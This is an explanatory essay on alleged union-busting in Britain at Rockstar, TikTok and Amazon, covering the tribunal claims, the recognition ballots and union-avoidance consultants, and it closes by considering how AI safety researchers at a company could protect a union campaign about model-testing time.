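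If Rockstar's British workforce was then about 1,600, as it was a year later, 10% would be 160 people and the union would have had 148 members, 12 short. Dismissing 31 of them would have left 117, or 43 short, which is a plausible motive for the dismissals. But the law at the time also required a union to show that most staff were likely to support recognition, so the union was further from recognition than the figure of 12 suggests.

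Another former employee told the tribunal that they believed managers had put staff on a "watch list" after they signed a petition about remote working, according to kmfm's *Employee fired by GTA developer Rockstar*. That belief proves little by itself. The screenshots are better evidence because they show that a senior manager received information about union members for years, whatever he used it for.

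The union says Rockstar marched people out of its buildings without warning and refused to hear appeals. Employees with at least two years' service could argue that such a dismissal was unfair in the ordinary sense, even if Rockstar honestly believed they had leaked secrets. If the tribunal agreed, they would get compensation without having to prove that Rockstar was trying to break the union.

The hearing began on 10 September 2026 and was scheduled to end on 15 October. Rockstar's lawyers asked for more time to cross-examine the former employees, according to GamingBolt's *Rockstar Games’ Union-Busting Tribunal Hearing*, and the hearing ended on 18 November, the day before the game came out. By then 23 people were still pursuing the claim.

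### Rockstar's staff vote against the union

The union survived the dismissals and, in the summer of 2026, asked Rockstar to recognise it voluntarily. Its president said the union was "stronger than ever". In October 2025, the month of the dismissals, IWGB members at another studio, ZA/UM, had become the first games workers in Britain to win recognition.

After four months of talks, Rockstar agreed to a ballot of almost all its British staff below director level. Jennifer Kolbe, its head of publishing, said that "if they want a union, they will have a union" (Gamereactor, *While the judge deliberates, 1,600 Rockstar staff are voting on a union*, 2026). A win would have given the union more than the CAC can order. The agreement would have covered pensions and bonuses as well as pay, hours and leave, and required Rockstar to consult the union about layoffs and the company's use of AI.

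Voting ran from 12 to 26 November. Staff voted against recognising the union by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). With 1,600 eligible voters, that is roughly 370 votes for and 1,120 against. The 31 could not vote, but their votes would have made almost no difference.

Their absence may have mattered in other ways. They had helped build the union, and colleagues who had watched them leave might reasonably have decided to avoid it. Staff also had to vote before the tribunal had ruled on whether the dismissals were lawful. But a three-to-one majority, with nearly everyone voting, is hard to explain by fear alone. Kolbe said the result showed strong support for dealing with the company directly. The IWGB said its members would keep organising.

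### TikTok closes the department

TikTok's content moderators in London, who removed harmful videos from the platform, were due to vote on union recognition in August 2025. About a week before the vote, TikTok began a redundancy process in which around 400 of them lost their jobs by Christmas, according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* (2026). The moderators wanted a union partly because of strict targets and what they described to The Independent as a stressful, high-pressure workplace.

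TikTok said it was restructuring and would stop moderating content in London. It planned to concentrate the work in fewer places and rely more on automated moderation. These are ordinary business reasons, and a company with offices in many countries might well have done the same without a union campaign.

The moderators point out that TikTok had recently announced that its British workforce would grow to 3,000, and that company documents from May showed plans to keep human moderators in London until at least the end of 2025, according to Workplace Journal's *TikTok faces legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*. The documents help their case less than they seem to, because many of the moderators stayed until nearly the end of the year. The short gap between the announcement and the vote is more suspicious.

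In December 2025 two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter claiming automatic unfair dismissal and punishment for union activity. The campaign group Foxglove supported them, as did United Tech and Allied Workers, the union branch that also organises at Google DeepMind. By mid-January a third moderator had joined them, and their claim had gone to an employment tribunal. They want their jobs back and their lost pay. TikTok calls the claims "baseless".

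Four people from another London team have brought a second claim, which may be easier to prove. TikTok made 11 of that team's quality analysts redundant on 1 December, all of them union members. Workplace Journal's *TikTok hit with second lawsuit over union member redundancies* (2026) reports the claimants' account that union members who applied to join a new team failed while non-members succeeded. The four had also been easy to identify as union members because they had worn union merchandise in the office, shared union messages on TikTok's internal platform and changed their profile pictures to union banners.

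The figure of 11 is stronger evidence if a smaller share of the analysts had joined the union. If half had joined, 11 analysts chosen at random would all be members about once in 2,000 tries, but if nine in ten had, this would happen almost a third of the time. The tribunal would also want to know how TikTok had scored the applicants for the new team.

No tribunal appears to have ruled on either claim. Even if the moderators win, a tribunal will find it hard to reinstate them in a department that no longer exists, so they can realistically expect money instead. There would also be no one left to take part in the vote that TikTok's announcement interrupted.

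### Amazon's 28 votes in Coventry

Amazon defeated the GMB, a general union, at its Coventry warehouse without needing to dismiss anyone. In a recognition ballot there in July 2024, 49.5% voted in favour on a turnout of 86%. The union lost by 28 votes, so it would have won if 15 people had switched sides.

The GMB had first applied to the CAC in 2023, when it believed that about 1,400 people worked at the site and said that about 800 of them, or 57%, were members. Amazon put the workforce at about 2,700, which would make the members less than 30% of it, and the union withdrew its application. The GMB accused Amazon of hiring more than 1,000 workers to dilute its support. Amazon said it hired to meet customer demand. Warehouses do hire for that reason, so the number of new workers alone doesn't establish Amazon's motive.

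The GMB said that before the 2024 ballot, managers called workers into hour-long meetings to hear arguments against the union. Amazon also displayed codes that workers could scan with their phones to generate an email to the GMB cancelling their membership. Amazon denied wrongdoing and said its employees were free to join a union or not, but that it preferred to talk to them directly.

The GMB began legal action over the codes. British law forbids employers to make workers an offer whose main purpose is to get them to leave a union, but it is debatable whether making it easier to resign counts as an offer. No ruling on the point appears to have been published. The ballot result stood, and under the three-year rule the union generally cannot apply again for the same workers until July 2027.

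Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, people hired after a union applies for recognition are generally not counted, which deals with one of the GMB's complaints. An employer that expects an application could still hire people before the union submits it.

### American consultants in Britain

Amazon had also fought a British union in 2001. It hired The Burke Group, a Californian union-avoidance firm, when a printing and media union sought recognition at its distribution centre near Milton Keynes. The union, which did not win recognition, alleged that Amazon held compulsory meetings and victimised or dismissed four union members.

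John Logan, an American scholar of labour relations, described the firm's British work in a 2008 report for the Trades Union Congress. American consultants began seeking clients in Britain after a 1999 law introduced compulsory union recognition, with ballots that employers could try to win. In 2007 the crisp maker Kettle Foods used a British offshoot of The Burke Group at its Norwich factory, where Unite was seeking recognition. News of this led to calls for a boycott of Kettle's crisps, but the staff rejected the union by 206 votes to 93.

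The union lost at Kettle by such a large margin that it might have lost even if the employer had hired no consultants. Britain has no equivalent of the American disclosure forms, so nobody can reliably count how often employers hire consultants or compare the results with those of other ballots. Staff at a British AI company might never learn that their managers' arguments came from a consultant.

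### What AI researchers would need to prove

The three recent disputes have lasted a long time without producing a judgment on the employer's motive.

| | Employer's explanation | Time without a ruling on motive, to early December 2026 | What became of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rockstar** | Leaked secrets | 13 months since the dismissals | Still organising, but lost its ballot by three to one |
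| **TikTok** | Restructuring | About 12 months since the redundancies | Department closed |
| **Amazon, Coventry** | Lawful campaigning and normal hiring | More than 28 months since the ballot | Cannot generally reapply until July 2027 |

Researchers who wanted interim relief would have to persuade a judge within weeks, usually before they had seen the company's internal records. At Rockstar, the informant seems to have become known only in September 2026, eight months after Judge Eccles refused to order pay. Researchers would therefore have to rely on evidence they already had, and the most useful would probably be examples of colleagues who had discussed the same facts outside the union and kept their jobs. These are much easier to collect before a dismissal, while the researcher still has access to the company's systems.

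Rockstar's argument would apply even more strongly to the eight researchers who want six weeks to test a model instead of one. "We have one week to test the new model" is a complaint about workload, but a competitor could also use it to estimate when the model will come out. A union chat that included staff from several AI companies would be useful for comparing testing schedules, but posting that sentence there would be dangerous. The eight could keep such details to a channel for colleagues who already know them, and give outsiders a general description. They should also assume that management may read both the channel and the description.

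TikTok's method would be harder to guard against. A company that closes its whole London safety team, or moves the testing to another country, does not single anyone out, so the researchers cannot compare their treatment with that of colleagues who stayed. They would need other evidence of the motive, such as plans that changed soon after the union asked for recognition. Moderators and safety testers are both exposed to this because their employer can keep selling its product while someone else, or an automated system, does the checking.
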